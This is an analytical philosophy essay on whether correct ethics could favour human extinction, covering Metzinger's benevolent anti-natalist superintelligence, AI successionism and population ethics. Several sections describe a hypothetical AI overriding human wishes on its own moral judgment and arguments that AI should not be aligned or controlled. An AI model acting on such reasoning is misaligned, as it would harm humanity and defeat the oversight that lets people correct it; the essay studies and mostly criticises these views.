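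Animals make this premise easier to defend. Knutsson quotes two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2, but caged hens −8 and −7. They disagreed most about chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8. Knutsson describes the ratings as judgement calls, and the disagreement suggests that nobody can currently calculate the balance for a single farm, let alone for the whole planet.

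The weaker premise doesn't make emptiness the best *possible* outcome, though. If some kind of being could have a good life, a utilitarian with enough power should fill the universe with such beings. Haggstrom must therefore assume that no sentient being could ever have more pleasure than suffering. If that is true only of biological creatures, the machine would exterminate them and then build hedonium.

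### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion partly by studying what humans value. People recognise it as better than they are at both science and moral reasoning. It is altruistic and respects the values its makers gave it, so its conclusion does not result from faulty goals.

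The machine knows that maximising happiness is one of the highest human values. But it finds that biological creatures suffer and fail to get what they want far more often than they could ever realise, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. It also finds that the bad in their lives almost always outweighs the good.

It also finds that suffering is not simply the opposite of happiness, because suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control and of the self disintegrating. People dimly recognise this when they judge it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. The machine infers that humans implicitly value minimising suffering even more than maximising happiness. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious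 beings on Earth. Humans cannot accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved drive to prolong their own existence, so the machine "decides to act benevolently".

Metzinger calls the machine's position anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence has negative value. He doesn't describe what the machine does next, but he notes that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't demand that anyone be killed. If people did stop, humanity would come to a peaceful end. But he expects that humans would immediately declare war on such a machine.

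The machine's argument has more premises than it needs. If lives almost never have a positive balance, ordinary utilitarianism already favours ending them, without giving suffering special weight. The special weight matters only if the first finding is wrong and many lives are mildly good. In that case, the argument relies on a weak inference from "helping sufferers is more urgent" to "suffering should be minimised". An ambulance should reach an injured person before anyone delivers concert tickets, but it doesn't follow that a world with no injuries and no concerts is better than a world with some of both. The appeal to future beings' interests is also puzzling, because if the machine succeeds, no such beings will exist to benefit. It would be clearer to say that the machine prevents lives that would have been bad for the people living them.

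Metzinger claims only that a purely ethical machine could conceivably reach this conclusion. He says the scenario is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He also denies that it needs moral realism. In his view, there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, and sentences about what people ought to do are neither true nor false. The machine looks for the best way to make humans' existing moral intuitions consistent.

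Metzinger also admits that the finding about the balance of suffering might be false, or that people might be able to make it false. In what he calls Scenario 2, meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make human lives truly worth living, perhaps with the machine's help. Wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could free them.

### Who decides what the machine means by ethics?

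Lukas Gloor wrote *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* for the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where researchers explore their own ideas about reducing suffering. He thinks there are many reasons to give suffering priority and that the concept of existence bias has substantial merit. But he objects that Metzinger doesn't explain how anyone taught the machine to do ethics, which Gloor considers a crucial part of the story.

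Gloor doubts that there is a single correct way to work out what people value. One method is to infer their values from their choices. People nearly always choose to go on living, so a machine using this method would treat their wish to survive as a value and never as a bias. Another method is to ask what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. But there are many ways to resolve a conflict between wanting to live and wanting to avoid suffering, and each gives a different answer. The machine can reach Metzinger's conclusion only if its builders made choices that allowed it.

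Suppose the machine presents its conclusion and most people strongly disagree. Gloor thinks they might accept it if the machine could eventually persuade them by argument, without trickery. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting the way they built it and trusting their own view of which outcomes are unacceptable. He leaves open whether people should rule out such a conclusion in advance. He would rather build an AI that helps people understand their own goals and finds a compromise between those goals. The compromise would probably exclude universal anti-natalism but could include Scenario 2.

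This is a strong objection to Metzinger's own version of the story, because if there are no moral facts, "better at moral reasoning" has no fixed meaning until someone defines it. It is much weaker against someone who thinks there is a correct answer for the machine to find. The case for compromise concerns what people should build, so it doesn't settle whether the machine's argument is sound.

### Nature and beauty

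A moral view can also recommend outcomes that are bad for humans because it values something other than well-being. Some environmentalists hold that ecosystems and other species are valuable in their own right, and that it would be better if humans were gone because we are destroying them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes two groups that accept this. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, and rules out any method that causes suffering or cuts lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a cancer and advocates killing everyone, but Torres treats it as a fringe exception. Someone who values ecosystems and other species in their own right can reply that other life may be safer with humans around, because only humans are able to deflect an asteroid.

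Moral views that value beauty could also recommend outcomes that are bad for humans. Knutsson describes a theory on which people should maximise a mixture of well-being and beauty while acting courageously. If a courageous person could destroy the world and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one, the theory would seem to require them to do so. Adding values to a theory doesn't protect humans if replacing them with other beings would realise those values better.

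### Going extinct and being extinct

These views differ on what, if anything, is bad about the end of humanity. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short. Torres sorts views by what they add to this shared judgment.

On equivalence views, a catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, but there is no further harm after the last person dies. Torres, who broadly holds this view, would see nothing bad in extinction if everyone freely chose to be childless. On further-loss views, the last death makes things much worse because humanity also loses its future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years, about 60,000 times as many as are alive now. On pro-extinctionist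 views, things improve once everyone is gone, however terrible the deaths were.

Torres doesn't classify most of the cases above, but the distinction can be extended to them:

| View | Going extinct | Being extinct | Torres's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility monster | A loss, which the monster's gains outweigh | Better, if the monster gets the resources | Depends on whether the monster exists |
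| Negative utilitarianism | Bad only for the suffering it causes | Better, if no other suffering takes its place | Pro-extinctionist |
| Traditional utilitarianism with replacement | A loss, which the replacements outweigh | Better with the replacements, usually worse without | Further-loss, unless there are replacements |
| Haggstrom's case | Bad only for the suffering it causes | The best possible outcome, once all sentient life is gone | Pro-extinctionist |
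| Metzinger's machine | Should be peaceful | Better than more human lives | Pro-extinctionist |
| Valuing nature for itself | Wrong if it involves killing, for most advocates | Better for other life | Pro-extinctionist |

Traditional utilitarians move between categories because happy machines could make up for the loss they care about. Other further-loss theorists care about things that machines might not replace. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who lists singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes among the things that would disappear with humanity.

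People sometimes disagree about whether an outcome would count as human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an intelligent machine that killed every human and survived would not have caused human extinction. *'Humanity'*, a philosophy paper on the word's meaning, observes that what people want to preserve often depends on what they value about humans. Two people who agree that extinction would be terrible may therefore want opposite futures.

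Most actual pro-extinctionists are less dangerous than Smart's ruler. David Benatar, the best-known living anti-natalist, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. A dying-extinction could still be quite bad for the last people, who would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating some new people could be justified, so that humanity shrinks in stages.

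### People who want AI to replace humanity

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published the following May, Faggella told a dissenting guest that the guest was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

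*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Successionists think machines could become morally superior to humans, so they consider it wrong to hold machines down or align them with human values. In their view, people should hand over the world to AI, even if humans then go extinct.

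The main premise is that value depends on capacities that a machine could have more of than any human. Faggella told the *Wall Street Journal* that moral value will not belong forever to creatures with "opposable thumbs", as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and no longer does, though he still finds the arguments compelling.

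The premise alone doesn't imply that humans should step aside. Parents may hope their children will surpass them without concluding that they should give up their own home and food. Successionists also need to show that humans and their successors can't share the universe, or that whatever humans use would be worth much more if their successors had it. Torres thinks sharing is implausible because "superior" beings would find humans useless and in the way. This prediction about what such beings would do doesn't show that they would be right to do it.

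The idea that AI should succeed humans predates the current argument about it. In 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark heard Google's cofounder Larry Page call digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the ethical objections to worrying about AI. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, even though the machines might displace humans from existence. But inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, since everyone's death is inevitable and people still have good reason to put it off.

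Some technology executives' beliefs are harder to determine. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Musk was ready for that to happen. Musk didn't say in that sentence what should happen to humans, so this reading goes beyond his words.

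Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in 2017, but as something to avoid. He wrote that people could be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres counts Altman among those who want humans to become a new species rather than be replaced by separate machines. Torres infers that ordinary humans would die out in either case, though Altman has not said so.

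Critics of replacement often object to the goal without disputing the value of the successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and the dissenting guest at the symposium, said that he wants AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, said that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that it should be a crime to try to build AI that could overpower people and has its own interests by design. A successionist might agree that this is a gamble, since nobody knows how to make sure that the successor would be worthy. But if someone did know, Bengio's objection would be somewhat weaker.

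Futurism makes a different objection, that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious, intelligent beings have an important place in the universe. These beliefs are compatible, because someone can think that such beings matter enormously and that humans are only one kind of them.

The objection works better against the philosopher Nick Land, who hopes for a future without humans but doesn't base that hope on anyone's well-being. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile account of Vincent Lê's essay on Land, traces his position to an attack on human narcissism. On this account, Land argues that people die, their values die with them, and the universe does not revolve around them. But the universe doesn't revolve around machines either, so his argument gives no reason to prefer a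 universe of machines to one with humans in it.

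## Does the hypothesis need moral truths that are independent of human wishes?

Doubting that there is a moral truth independent of what people want is not, by itself, a reason to dismiss the hypothesis, even though the phrase "correct ethics" suggests such a truth. Some accounts of morality do limit how harmful the right action could be to humans. Metaethics studies what morality is, as opposed to what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists among its questions whether there are moral facts and whether moral standards are relative to cultures.

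### If moral truth doesn't depend on us

Huemer (2008) defends moral realism in *Revisionary Intuitionism*. On this view, torturing puppies is wrong however anyone feels about it, and an act could be permissible even if everyone had the intuition that it was wrong. Huemer compares intuition to eyesight. Physical objects exist whether or not anyone looks at them, and people learn about them by looking, though they sometimes make mistakes.

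If moral facts are independent of human wishes, nothing guarantees that they suit us, just as a patient's hope that a lump is benign doesn't make it so. A realist may count people's wish to survive as something that matters, but the wish doesn't determine how much it matters. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% towards anti-realism. Dung also allows in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction is morally good.

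Moral realism, the view that some moral truths are independent of human wishes, doesn't alone give us reason to expect that the right action would be very harmful to humans. It leaves open which moral claims are true. A realist can hold that killing humans is always wrong. If that is true, realism protects people better than rival views do, because killing would stay wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. None of the six premises of the hedonium argument mentions realism, and adding it as a seventh wouldn't make the others more likely to be true.

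If moral realism is true, someone might argue that the moral truth is unlikely to suit humans because it could be anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether it is possible that people should maximise helium, and countless other rules like this one would use our atoms for something else. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), a reply to Carlsmith, argues that basic moral truths could not have been different, so the truth is not a random draw from possible rules. It also argues that people already know some of these truths, for example that well-being matters in itself and helium doesn't. Similarly, someone who hasn't worked out 347 times 29 still knows that it isn't 6, and the infinite number of wrong answers doesn't make a strange answer likely.

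In *The Meaning of Right*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argues against his younger self, who found it plausible that the goodness of human happiness was as much a self-serving delusion as the justice of slavery. He now wishes he had asked himself how he knew that "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" wasn't the whole of morality. If he could rule that out, he already knew something about morality.

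These replies work well against helium but much less well against hedonium. Someone who wants to build hedonium agrees that well-being matters, and wants as much of it as possible. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* also accepts that the truth might surprise even our idealised selves, as long as it is close to what we believe. But similar theories can recommend very different futures. Two people might agree about promises, charity and the badness of pain, and disagree only about whether an enormous gain in happiness could justify killing. They might behave identically all their lives, but if each had power over a galaxy, one would leave humanity alone and the other would replace it. So the correct ethics could be disastrous for us even if our moral beliefs are only slightly wrong.

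Realists have a reason to accept this risk. If someone wanted nothing except helium even after perfect reflection, a realist could say that this person was mistaken. That requires allowing that what someone endorses on reflection can differ from what is true. *Ruling Out Helium-Maximizing* holds that we need not fear a large difference in our own case if we can know that our attitudes are roughly right, though the helium-lover would presumably also claim to know this about their own attitudes.

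Huemer thinks reflection can succeed even when most intuitions are wrong, so humans might be able to discover that they were mistaken. He imagines a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. The detective can be fairly confident that the two are right, because two people are unlikely to hit on the same wrong number by chance. Correct intuitions should likewise tend to fit together. But the example only works if the witnesses haven't talked to each other, and human intuitions may not be independent in that way. All humans descend from creatures that did well by wanting to survive, so when nearly everyone judges that humanity should continue, they may agree because of that shared ancestry and not because they are right.

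### If morality comes from us

Other philosophers base morality on human attitudes. Constructivists hold that our practical commitments determine which claims about what we ought to do are true, and Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to give a precise account of "ought" for this view. On ideal-advisor theories, what is right or good for a person is what a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of them would recommend. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the closely related view that people should value whatever their idealised selves would value.

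Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's version, illustrates idealisation with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring that, because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Similarly, to work out what is right, people would have to ask what they themselves would want if they knew many more facts, had considered many more arguments and understood themselves much better.

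On Yudkowsky's account, "right" refers to an enormous calculation that human minds carry out imperfectly. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Nobody can write it all down, but it has definite answers. Arbital compares it to counting apples. There can be six apples on a table even if everyone miscounts them, and a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add an apple. Similarly, if a pill made everyone want to kill, killing would not become right, because "right" refers to the calculation that people's actual minds are attempting, and the drugged people would be acting on something else.

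Arbital classes this as a kind of moral realism, since there is a fact about what the calculation yields. But human minds determine which calculation it is, so on this view morality isn't independent of human attitudes in the way Huemer claims.

Suppose nearly all humans would still refuse to be turned into hedonium if they knew every relevant fact and had heard every good argument. If what is right for people is whatever they would endorse after full reflection, it can't be right for these people to accept it. On this view, they haven't all missed some further moral fact, just as the inventors of a game can't all have missed one of its rules.

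Yudkowsky once thought that if he ever discovered an external, objective morality, which he calls "a great light in the sky", it would be his duty to obey it. He came to think that there is no evidence for one and that he would have no moral reason to follow it if it existed. If the light announced that pain is better than happiness, obeying it would still be his own decision. A realist can object that this makes moral truth sound like an order from a stranger. If it is true that people ought to do something, it is odd to ask why they ought to care. This objection seems fair, but a realist then has to explain how a truth unconnected to anything people care about could give them a reason to act.

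### Where the protection fails

A morality built from human attitudes protects people only from conclusions they would reject after reflection, and reflection might change what they endorse. Yudkowsky's usual example is slavery, which people once practised without thinking it needed a defence. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks choosing a superintelligence's goals and asking for glorious deaths in battle, among other things. People today might be just as mistaken about hedonium. Since Yudkowsky's calculation includes arguments nobody has heard yet, horror at replacing humanity is evidence that doing so would be wrong but doesn't settle the question.

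It is also unclear what counts as reflection. Arbital excludes arguments that merely hack the brain, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that changes the mind of anyone who looks at it. A harder case is a woman who takes a drug that removes her fear of death, studies ethics for a thousand years and concludes that humanity should make way for happier beings. The drug may have given her more self-control or tampered with her values. To decide which, we need a standard for good reflection, and on these theories the standard must be one that people would endorse on reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the view's problems, and doubts that the view can supply an authoritative standard of value. Someone could stipulate that no good process of reflection ends in approval of human extinction. This would rule out such approval by definition, but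 it wouldn't show whether people were right to reject extinction.

Another difficulty is that people might reach different conclusions after reflection. Yudkowsky hopes that humans with intact brains would largely agree, because they share a basic psychology. He imagines three people who find a pie. They would probably all think of splitting it equally, unless one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, and even then an equal split is fair. Some commenters on *The Meaning of Right* were less hopeful. One objected that each person may use "right" to refer to a different calculation, and another called the theory a type of "anti-realist relativism".

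Arbital's version ties the calculation to one person at one moment, so people may not agree. Suppose that after full reflection, 99% of eight billion people would reject hedonium and 1% would embrace it. Then 80 million people could truthfully call replacing humanity with it right, in their sense of the word, while everyone else could truthfully call it wrong. The majority would have strong reasons to stop the minority, even without an argument that the minority would have to accept.

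Humans' own values might also support an outcome that is very harmful to humans. Many people are committed to impartiality and also want humanity to continue. These commitments conflict if beings that are happier than humans, or need far fewer resources, become possible. Someone who thinks hard about the conflict might find that she cares more about impartiality, and conclude from her own values that such beings should replace humans.

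The clearest example is Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence, which reasons only from intuitions people already have and so needs no moral facts. Strictly speaking, it has no correct ethics to discover. But it makes little difference to the humans who would die out whether the argument for their extinction starts from a moral fact independent of them or from one of their own values.

Humanity could be in a position similar to that of slaveholders who believed that all men are created equal. Applied consistently, that principle condemned their way of life, so by their own standards they had to give up something they badly wanted to keep. The comparison is imperfect because the slaves already existed and had a complaint against their owners, whereas the minds that might replace humans don't exist yet.

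It isn't obvious that people who find such a conflict in their values should resolve it in favour of impartiality. Schwartz and Velasco explain "ought" partly in terms of entailment. If someone ought to do whatever follows from her commitments, she can be bound by a conclusion she would never accept, just as a theorem follows from the axioms of geometry even if a student who accepts the axioms refuses to believe it. But most people are also firmly committed to the survival of their families and of humanity, and logic alone doesn't determine which commitment they should give up.

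Yudkowsky's account makes it less likely that impartial happiness would outweigh everything else, because happiness is only one item on a long list that also includes survival, justice and individuality. He thinks any item can be outweighed by others. He would normally pull a child off a railway track, for example, but not if doing so left everyone on Earth unable to love. This protects humans from a theory in which only pleasure matters, but the protection isn't guaranteed, because survival can be outweighed too.

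On an ideal-advisor theory, most people's refusal to accept the machine's conclusion does not prove the conclusion wrong if Metzinger is right that the refusal comes from existence bias, because full reflection would have to correct for that bias. The dispute then depends on whether the wish to go on existing is one of people's values or something that stops them from seeing their values clearly.

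### If no moral claim is true, or only true for a group

Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so no act is right or wrong. The hypothesis is then false as stated, because the right action can't harm anyone if there is no right action. This is only partly reassuring, because it is also untrue that killing everyone is wrong. Humans could still prefer to survive and act on that preference. Yudkowsky says he would try to save lives even if there were no morality, and that the absence of moral facts shouldn't be confused with a moral fact that everything has zero value. But someone who prefers hedonium to human survival wouldn't be making a moral mistake either.

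According to relativists, moral claims are true only for a group. Huemer points out that many societies have accepted polygamy, infanticide and slavery, and a cultural relativist can take this as evidence that moral truth varies from place to place. If a society's standards favoured handing the world to machines, doing so would be right for that society, even if it were wrong for all its neighbours. If the relevant group is all of humanity, extinction might be wrong because almost everyone rejects it. Smaller groups offer less safety, since some have practised human sacrifice without thinking it wrong. On the simplest version of relativism, a group can't be wrong about its basic standards, but it can still be wrong about what they imply. A group that is sincerely committed to impartiality therefore faces the same danger as Metzinger's humans.

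The accounts compare as follows:

| Account of morality | Could ethics harm humans greatly? | Could we be wrong about it? | Could reflection reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes, because nothing ties the truth to our wishes | Yes, even after full reflection | Only if enough of our intuitions are connected to the truth |
| Constructivism | Yes, if our own commitments require it | Yes, if we haven't worked out what they imply | Yes, though it may not settle conflicts between commitments |
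| Ideal-advisor theories | Only if our idealised selves would endorse it | Yes now, but not after ideal reflection | Yes, if we can say what ideal reflection is |
| Yudkowsky's account | Only if the calculation behind "right" favours it, which many human values make unlikely | Yes, as we can be wrong about a sum | In part, but nobody can complete the calculation |
| Relativism | Yes, for a group whose standards require it | Only about what the group's standards imply | Yes, by examining those standards |
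| Error theory | No, but it doesn't forbid the harm either | Yes, whenever we think an act is right or wrong | It could reveal only that no moral claim is true |

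## Can enough small lives outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones?

Whatever morality is, the argument for replacing humans with minimal minds requires a way to rank populations of different sizes. The total view provides a ranking, but many philosophers reject it because of one implication. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine a population, A, of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. On the total view, some much larger population, Z, would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He was convinced that A was better, but never found a plausible theory that explained why.

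In a life barely worth living, the good slightly outweighs the bad, so the life isn't miserable. Parfit pictured a drab existence of "muzak and potatoes", with just enough mild pleasure to make it better than nothing. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, suspects that many ordinary lives are no better than this once people subtract the bad from the good.

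If the Repugnant Conclusion refutes the total view, the hedonium argument fails as it stands. But replacing humans could still be right unless a better theory ranks them above the minds that would take their place.

### Huemer's proof

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Its main argument compares three worlds. At a well-being level of 0, living is neither better nor worse for someone than not existing.

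| World | Inhabitants | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living. This follows from the principle that any change of this kind makes a world better, which Huemer calls the Benign Addition Principle.

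Z is better than A+ because the same people have more well-being in total and on average, and it is shared more equally. The top million people lose 98 units each, or 98 million altogether, but the other 99 million gain 2 each, or 198 million. Huemer calls the principle behind this step Non-anti-egalitarianism. Under this principle, sharing well-being more equally can't be bad enough to cancel a gain in both the total and the average.

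The last principle is transitivity. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. This rules out circular rankings. Someone who preferred P to Q, Q to R and R to P would pay a little to swap P for R, then R for Q, then Q for P, and end up with P again but less money.

Huemer compares the worlds only by the well-being in them and assumes they are equal in justice, knowledge and so on. But his proof doesn't assume that the world with the greater sum is always better. Someone who dislikes the total view can still find each of the three principles obvious, and together they imply that Z is better.

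Huemer also has an argument that doesn't depend on this proof. Watching a music video and then eating a sandwich seems as good as doing both at once, if neither pleasure affects the other. So ten minutes at level 10 are as good as five minutes at level 20. It also seems at least as good for two people to enjoy one of these pleasures each as for one person to enjoy both in turn. If so, doubling the number of people can make up for halving their average well-being, and enough people can make up for any reduction that leaves their lives worth living. A critic might reply that the argument is about pleasures, not lives, since a life's excellence may depend partly on how its parts fit together.

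Parfit's later argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which he wanted to resist, seems to fail. Its premise is that for any group of people with good lives, some larger group with slightly worse lives would be better. Repeating this step is supposed to lead down to Z. But Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that well-being can keep falling without ever reaching the level in Z. For example, it could drop from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, and so on, without going below 50. Broome concludes that there is no paradox, though he accepts that stronger premises do imply the Repugnant Conclusion. His objection doesn't affect Huemer's proof, which reaches Z in two steps.

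### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up at least one of Huemer's three principles. The simplest alternative is to rank worlds by average well-being. A then ranks above both A+ and Z. But suppose someone must add either one person at −10 or 99 million people at 1 to world A. The one miserable person lowers the average by about a ten-thousandth of a unit, while the 99 million lower it from 100 to about 2. On the average view, adding the miserable person is therefore better, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

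The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people who have nothing to do with it. Whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought this was absurd, and Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, treats it as a serious objection to any theory with this feature.

The average view doesn't always avoid conclusions like Parfit's either. Suppose a billion people already live at −100. Adding a million excellent lives at 100 raises the average only to about −99.8. Adding 100 billion lives at 1 raises it to 0, so the average view favours the barely good lives. Spears and Budolfson (2018), in *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, argue that all the leading theories, including the average view, imply a "very repugnant" conclusion, in which the larger population also contains terrible lives.

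Critical-level views still add up the value of lives, but a life adds value only if its welfare is above a set level. If the critical level is 10, a life at 3 is good for the person living it but doesn't make the world better. Huemer follows Broome in thinking that, on this view, such a life should make the world worse. Each person in Z contributes 3 minus 10, or −7, so Z scores −700 million and A scores 90 million. But a million people in torment at −100 score only −110 million. The view therefore ranks Z, where everyone has a life worth living, below a world where everyone is in torment. This seems much worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

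On diminishing-value views, each additional happy life adds less to the world than the one before. The versions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Thomas Hurka described work like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, so they also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. (Ng prefers the total view.) Theodore Sider's version avoids that conclusion, but it can rank one world below another even when the first has greater total well-being, higher average well-being and more equality.

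Huemer asks why the value of a happy life should diminish at all. An extra $100 matters less to a rich man than to a poor one because it adds less to his well-being, but a unit of well-being always adds one unit of well-being. Another problem arises if every million happy people come with one unhappy person. If the value of the happy lives levels off while the harm of the unhappy ones keeps adding up, a large enough population of this kind would be bad overall, even though almost everyone in it is happy.

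Parfit preferred perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if the loss brings people a great net benefit. He thought that Mozart's music might be one of these things, and that no amount of muzak could make up for losing it. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could appear. Perfectionism might also imply that it is more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medicine.

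Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, uses a gamble to challenge Parfit's last version of the idea. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed world with ten times as many people as Z, and a gamble that almost certainly leads to Z but might lead to A. If the chance of A is small enough, the guarantee is surely better. Suppose one in a hundred is small enough. Then A's advantage over Z must be far less than a million times the guaranteed world's advantage over Z. But Parfit also held that the value of additional worthwhile lives doesn't diminish. A world with a trillion times as many people as the guaranteed world should therefore have an advantage over Z well above a million times as large, which makes it better than A. Someone could reply that even the smallest chance of A is worth more than any number of drab lives, but few people would choose that way.

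The idea that no number of small things can match one great thing has worse implications when applied to bad things. Many people deny that a vast number of lives just short of being worth living could be worse than ten billion lives of constant agony. It also seems plausible that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen shows that these two claims, with some standard assumptions about ranking, imply that a single sufficiently tortured life outweighs any number of happy lives. Since someone will almost certainly live such a life if humanity continues, this seems to count in favour of human extinction. Mogensen doesn't endorse this result, but people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion because they dislike adding up small amounts should consider that the same dislike can lead to it.

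Jan Narveson proposed that one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Z is worse than A for the original million people. It isn't better for the other 99 million, because they have no well-being in A to compare with their lives in Z. But the same reasoning applies to bad lives. If someone could benefit everyone alive slightly by creating ten billion people in constant agony, Narveson's view implies that the change would be an improvement. His view also violates transitivity in Huemer's worlds, because A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z.

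Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. They hold that a slightly weaker pleasure can always be better if it lasts much longer, but that after enough of these steps the result is worse than the original. They think no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer doesn't share this intuition, and points out that it fades when the ecstasy is short. A thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. Mogensen says he can't take giving up transitivity seriously. He finds it more plausible that for some pairs of populations, neither is better and they aren't equally good, but that may leave people with no answer about which world to bring about.

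### What Arrhenius's theorems show

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems about ranking populations. Each starts from a short list of conditions that seem hard to deny individually and shows that no ranking can meet them all, so these difficulties aren't just a failure to find the right theory. One such condition is that adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones. Another is that the world doesn't get worse when everyone in it benefits and happy people join them. The list typically also includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it.

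The theorems show that anyone who denies the Repugnant Conclusion must also deny something else that looks about as certain. They don't prove the Repugnant Conclusion, because they don't establish which condition to give up. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that this is a problem for theories that value many things besides well-being, as well as for utilitarianism.

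Thomas thinks the theorems don't prove what they are meant to. He argues that some use a condition about equality that doesn't match what egalitarians believe. Others assume that a series of small steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one. He compares these to the old puzzle about baldness. If losing one hair never makes a man bald, then a man who loses all of them still isn't bald. Most people conclude that "bald" is vague, and Thomas suggests that "better" may be vague too. This helps where an argument depends on many small steps, but Huemer's has only two. Thomas also admits that the theories he uses to illustrate this vagueness don't seem very promising.

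In the joint statement *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed that a theory of population ethics doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be acceptable. Some signed because they think the conclusion is true, others because they are unsure. Tännsjö and Broome both signed. The statement is evidence that the total view is a respectable position, but it is weak evidence that the view is correct, since people who think the conclusion refutes the view had no reason to sign.

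### Insects, microbes and machines

Parfit's worlds contain only people, but a hedonist has no reason to leave out other beings. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) argues that if an ant feels a little pleasure, enough ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of very happy humans. A utilitarian who had to choose between creating the two populations should then create the ants. Sebo thinks it is better to accept this than to give up the parts of utilitarianism that imply it.

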